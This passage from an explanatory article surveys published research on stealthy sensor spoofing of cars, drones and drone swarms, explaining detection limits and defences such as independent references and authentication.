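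Combining detectors is better supported, provided that the attacker cannot falsify the data for all of them. In another test by Chebolu and colleagues, a detector for crop data from five sources had blind spots for 6 of the 31 possible combinations of compromised sources. Adding an independent check of one source reduced these to 2, and adding a check of a second source eliminated them. PercepGuard's results with speed data fit this pattern, including the decline when the attacker controlled every sensor it used. A separate check may also be safer than feeding more data into the same network, because false values in the new data cannot affect the original check.

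VOGUES, by Muller and colleagues, adds such a check for camera images. One network estimates the positions of an object's parts, VOGUES compares these with the output of the object detector and tracker, and an LSTM checks that the parts move consistently over time. VOGUES detected an average of 96.8 per cent of attacks with 3.3 per cent false alarms. To evade it, informed attackers needed changes to the image 30 times as strong as those in earlier attacks on tracking. The 30-fold figure doesn't measure how often such attackers would succeed.

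## Are there attacks that no detector can recognise?

In theory there are, and control theorists have worked out conditions under which no amount of training data would expose them. A detector can respond only to a difference between false readings and genuine ones. Some attacks keep that difference smaller than the sensors' normal noise. Others make everything the detector compares consistent, so there is no difference to find. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* lists machine learning among the defences against sophisticated or stealthy GPS spoofing, provided the training data are diverse enough, but better training would not expose these two kinds of attack.

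### How long noise can hide an error

Noise hides a constant error only until enough readings are averaged. The earlier car's GPS residual has a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, so no single reading would reveal a false signal that adds 0.15 metres to every residual. But the average of 900 independent readings has a standard deviation of only 0.05 metres, so the error would then stand out by three standard deviations. An attack can stay hidden indefinitely only if its effect on the residuals fades so quickly that the accumulated effect stays small.

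Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, defined such an attack without assuming any particular detector. Let p_D be the probability that a detector raises an alarm during the attack, and p_F its probability of a false alarm. For a detector that guesses at random, the two are equal. An attack is ε-stealthy if every possible detector satisfies

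p_D − p_F ≤ ε

at all times. If ε is 0.1 and the operator accepts a false alarm probability of 1 per cent, no detector can catch the attack with a probability above 11 per cent.

To check whether an attack meets this definition, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence K, a standard measure of how easily two sets of random data can be told apart. Here it compares all the readings up to a given moment with those that would have arrived without an attack. The attack is ε-stealthy if K never exceeds

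ln[1 / (1 − ε²)]

A K of 0.01 corresponds to an ε of about 0.1. The constant error of 0.15 metres adds 0.005 to K with every reading, so by the third reading K exceeds 0.01 and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Errors without limit

Khazraei and Pajic proved that on some systems an attacker can make ε as small and the error as large as desired. The proof requires two properties:

- With the controller working, small differences fade. If two identical vehicles start a distance d₀ apart and meet the same disturbances, the distance between them stays below κ d₀ λ^t, where κ is a constant and λ is less than 1.
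- Without feedback, small differences grow. Two vehicles that receive the same commands can end up any distance apart, however close together they started.

Engineers design controllers to make differences fade. A drone also appears to meet the growth condition, because two drones with slightly different tilts soon move away from each other if their motors receive identical commands.

The proof uses an imaginary second vehicle that obeys the same physics and starts very close to the real one. During the attack, the controller receives readings that fit this imaginary vehicle, including ordinary noise. The controller steers the imaginary vehicle well, so the readings soon match those of a normal journey. The real vehicle receives commands meant for the imaginary one and drifts away. The state estimator's output also converges to what it would have been without the attack, so an operator watching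 the map would see a normal route.

Each reading adds less to K than the one before. If the first adds 0.001 and each later one adds 90 per cent as much as the one before it, K can never exceed 0.001 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.01, however many readings the detector receives. A smaller initial difference makes the attack even harder to detect, and the only drawback for the attacker is that the attack takes longer.

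The theorem holds however the detector works, so it covers neural networks with unlimited training data. Unlike the attackers who evaded PercepGuard, this attacker does not need to know which detector the vehicle has.

Its other assumptions are demanding. The attacker must control every sensor and know the equations of motion, as well as the vehicle's exact state and control commands at every moment. The noise must follow a bell curve. In a system without noise, even the slightest false value would be detectable in theory.

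Khazraei and Pajic also considered an attacker who can only estimate the vehicle's state. Under stricter conditions the error can still grow without limit, but ε then depends on how good the estimates are. Their upper limit on K for this case keeps rising because a term is added with every reading. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the attack will stay hidden, and a detector with a long enough record might expose it.

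A drone that navigates only by GPS and an IMU may be much easier to deceive. *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2024) showed that an attacker who falsifies only the GPS measurements can move such a drone any distance off course without triggering any existing detector. The result again requires a controller that makes small differences fade, but the attacker needs no model of the drone. The IMU offers little protection because its readings are the same at rest as at constant velocity, so they don't contradict a false motion that begins gradually enough.

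The result does not cover a car with wheel sensors or a drone that also watches the ground with a camera. It also assumes the attacker can choose the exact false values, whereas a real GPS spoofer can usually control the reported position only to within metres.

A camera helps only if its images are genuine. *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2023) simulated a drone that followed a ground vehicle or landed on it. The simulated attacker falsified the drone's images along with its GPS and inertial data, so that the landing marker moved as the drone's equations of motion required. The drone strayed from the vehicle or landed in the wrong place, and neither a chi-square test nor a neural detector recognised the attack. If only the images had been falsified, the other sensors would probably have exposed the attack. The paper assumed that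 the attacker had access to the drone's data network, rather than projecting light at a real camera.

### When the damage stays limited

Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, reached a more reassuring result for linear systems that settle by themselves. Their attacker also controls every sensor and knows the whole system, including the Kalman filter and the detector, and never lets the detector raise an alarm. For a single measured quantity, the error that the attack adds to the filter's estimate cannot exceed

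L σ √α / (1 − F)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the residual, α is the alarm threshold for d², and L is the filter's gain, which determines how strongly the filter reacts to a residual. F is the share of an estimation error that remains after one step without correction. The formula for several quantities has the same form but uses matrices.

Suppose σ is 1 metre, L is 0.5 and α is 6.63, the threshold for 1 per cent false alarms. The attack can then add at most 2.6 metres if F is 0.5, and at most 12.9 metres if F is 0.9. This limit grows without bound as F approaches 1.

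For position, F equals 1. If the filter places a drone 10 metres too far north and receives no genuine correction, the error will still be there a second later. In the example, an attacker could then add up to 1.3 metres to the error with every reading. The limit therefore suits the chemical reactor that Murguia and Ruths simulated, whose temperatures settle by themselves, much better than a vehicle that depends on GPS.

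They also calculated how much a detector gains from using earlier readings. With the cumulative sum test, the long-term limit has the same form, except that b, the allowance subtracted from each squared residual, replaces α. For two measurements, α is 9.2 at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent and 4.6 at 10 per cent, while b can be about 2. The single-reading test therefore permits errors 1.5 to 2.1 times as large. They report a factor of at least 2, but their formula gives that only for false alarm rates below about 2 per cent. In the reactor simulation, the factor was 1.28. To evade the cumulative sum test, the attacker also needs to know the running sum when the attack begins, which is hard to find out from outside.

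An attack that never causes an alarm can be suspicious for that reason. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent that checks ten readings a second should raise about six false alarms a minute. A minute with no alarms would happen by chance only about once in 400 minutes, so a program that counted the alarms could detect their absence. Murguia and Ruths limit the damage from attacks that fool one specific detector, while the theorem of Khazraei and Pajic applies to every detector.

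### A swarm that shifts together

False evidence that agrees can hide an attack even without any noise. Drones in a swarm can measure the distances between them by radio and compare these with the distances between their GPS positions. Suppose a false signal shifts every reported position by the same amount c. For any two drones with reported positions x₁ and x₂,

(x₁ + c) − (x₂ + c) = x₁ − x₂

The attack leaves all the distances unchanged, so a detector that uses only distances receives the same input with and without the attack. It cannot recognise the attack, whatever its design or training.

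*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, published in August 2026, tested GNSS spoofing of drone swarms in simulation. One existing swarm detector flagged only 1 of 60 attacked flights (1.7 per cent), although its threshold allowed 5 per cent false alarms. A second detector, which directly compares GPS distances with measured ones, had an area under the curve of 0.48 to 0.49 for shifts of 5 and 20 centimetres per second, about the same as guessing.

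A real attack would not shift all the drones by exactly the same amount. In a simulated swarm of eight drones, the distance check detected the attack if the formation stretched by 0.2 per cent a second, and with larger swarms it detected even smaller distortions. But in experiments with real transmitters that the study cites, the relative distances were wrong by an average of only 0.97 metres at about 1 kilometre. If the error shrinks in proportion to the distance, it is about 5 millimetres for drones 5 metres apart, far below the 10-centimetre noise in the simulated distance measurements. With errors of that size, the check still missed nearly all the attacks.

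### A reference that drifts

A single trusted reference outside the swarm's GPS is enough to reveal a common shift. It could be a drone's camera view of a landmark whose position is on a map. References have errors of their own, however. The study considers one that drifts at up to g centimetres per second, and an attack that starts at time t_s and shifts the GPS positions at v centimetres per second. In the worst case, both move in the same direction. The difference between GPS and the reference is then

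r(t) = |v (t − t_s) − g t|

once the attack has begun. Without an attack, the drift alone produces a difference of g T by the end of the period watched, T. The alarm threshold has to be about that high to avoid false alarms, so the attack triggers an alarm only if

v (T − t_s) − g T > g T

which means

v > 2g / (1 − t_s/T)

The factor of 2 appears because the drift helps the attacker both by forcing the defender to raise the threshold and by cancelling part of the false shift.

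Suppose g is 1 centimetre per second and the attack starts 20 seconds into an 80-second period, so t_s/T is 0.25. The reference drifts by 80 centimetres over the full period. To trigger an alarm, the false shift has to reach 160 centimetres in the remaining 60 seconds, which requires a speed of 2.67 centimetres per second. In simulation, the slowest shift the detector could detect was 2.66g + 1.3, or about 4 centimetres per second. The extra 1.3 probably comes from noise in the individual reference positions. An attacker who stayed just below this speed could move the swarm about 2.4 metres in those 60 seconds.

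Watching for longer lowers the floor, but never below 2g, and it gives the shift more time to grow. Noise aside, an attack at the floor produces a shift of 2gT over a period of length T. With the same reference, that is 1.6 metres in 80 seconds and 16 metres in 800 seconds.

The formula applies only to shifts at constant speed and to detectors that judge each difference separately. A detector that also uses earlier differences can detect that the difference starts changing at a new rate when the attack begins. However, the study's detector took 33 seconds to detect an attack that started slowly and then accelerated, compared with 6 seconds for a steady one.

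The drones' own inertial sensors also revealed the shift. A monitor that tracked the residuals in each drone's Kalman filter caught all 20 attacked flights at each of four speeds from 2 to 20 centimetres per second, while the autopilot's built-in checks raised no alarm. In a test with slower shifts, the monitor caught 10 of 10 attacked flights at 1 centimetre per second but only 1 of 10 at 0.5. It raised false alarms at the same rate, in 1 of 10 normal flights, so the test gives no evidence that it can detect the slower shift.

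This fits the theorem about drones with only GPS and an IMU, and it suggests how much staying hidden limits an attack in practice. At 0.5 centimetres per second, a drone strays 9 metres in a half-hour flight, which could matter beside a building but is far less than the unlimited error in the theorem.

All of the swarm results come from simulation. The study ran ArduPilot's actual software on simulated drones, but it used no radio signals. The distances between the drones and most of the reference positions came from the simulator, with noise added.

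### False objects that match

Camera and lidar data can also both show an object that does not exist. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) added a false car to 200 KITTI scenes and a false pedestrian to another 200, each 20 to 40 metres ahead. They inserted a picture of the object into the camera image and a cluster of points at the matching place in the lidar data. They counted an attack as successful if the perception model reported the right kind of object there with a confidence above 0.5. The attack succeeded in 342 of the 400 scenes (85.5 per cent), with a rate of 88 per cent for cars and 83 per cent for pedestrians.

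Khan and Hasan created the attack by altering the data, without sending a physical signal to any sensor. They assumed a projected image would reach the camera as intended, and left out sunlight and surface reflectivity. On a road, the two false signals would also have to stay aligned while the car moved, and they could not test this with separate scenes.

The 85.5 per cent does not measure how much the matching picture contributed. The model used PointPillars, a network originally designed for lidar data alone, so the false points might have been enough without the picture.

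Even when camera and lidar agree, other evidence may contradict them. Khan and Hasan added false points but kept the real ones, so the scan could still contain echoes from behind the false object, which a solid object would block. CARLO's beam count is designed to catch this contradiction, and a comparison with earlier scans might also expose the false object. The experiment is still a useful warning for developers who rely on fusion as a defence, because researchers have tested few attacks against systems that combine sensors.

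### What moves the limits

An independent reference changes the assumptions behind these results. The general theorem assumes the attacker controls every sensor, and the swarm detectors fail because all their positions come from GPS. In the swarm simulation, adding accurate references lowered the slowest detectable shift from 10 to 6 centimetres per second.

References can also help the drones correct their positions, as well as detect an attack. In one test, the GPS positions of eight drones were wrong by about 10.1 metres. Four of the drones had a trusted reference, and a program used the distances between the drones to locate the other four to within 0.39 metres. One reference is enough to detect a common shift, but restoring every position requires at least three that do not lie in a straight line.

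The references have to be independent of one another as well as of GPS. In one simulation, the detection rate fell from 100 to 17 per cent when the references shared errors. When an attacker controlled a quarter of the references, the program still located the drones to within 0.31 metres, but the error rose to 2.27 metres when the attacker controlled half. Coverage was also limited, as the simulated camera was accurate to about 6 centimetres but lost sight of the landmarks beyond about 4 metres.

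Authentication prevents an attacker from supplying some kinds of false evidence. Galileo's authentication data let a suitable receiver reject a forged message even if the false position is plausible. However, they do not prove that the signal arrived on time, and a delayed copy of a genuine signal also produces a false distance. Authenticating satellite signals also does not protect an IMU or a lidar.

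The vehicle also needs trustworthy time stamps. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) used hacking rather than spoofing to falsify only the timing of the sensor data. Delaying the lidar by one scan reduced the accuracy of car detection by up to 88.5 per cent. They argue that PercepGuard and PhyScout would miss such an attack because the data themselves are genuine.

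Longer observation helps if evidence keeps accumulating. In the swarm study, a detector with an outside reference caught shifts as slow as 0.25 centimetres per second, probably because those flights lasted 400 seconds instead of 80. Another program estimated the reference's drift and the attack together. With at least 10 seconds of data from before the attack, it found the attack's start with an average error of 0.4 to 3.4 seconds and its speed to within 0.2 to 0.5 centimetres per second. With less data, the error in the speed rose to about 10 centimetres per second. If the drift and the attack start together and follow the same course, more data from the same sensors cannot separate them.
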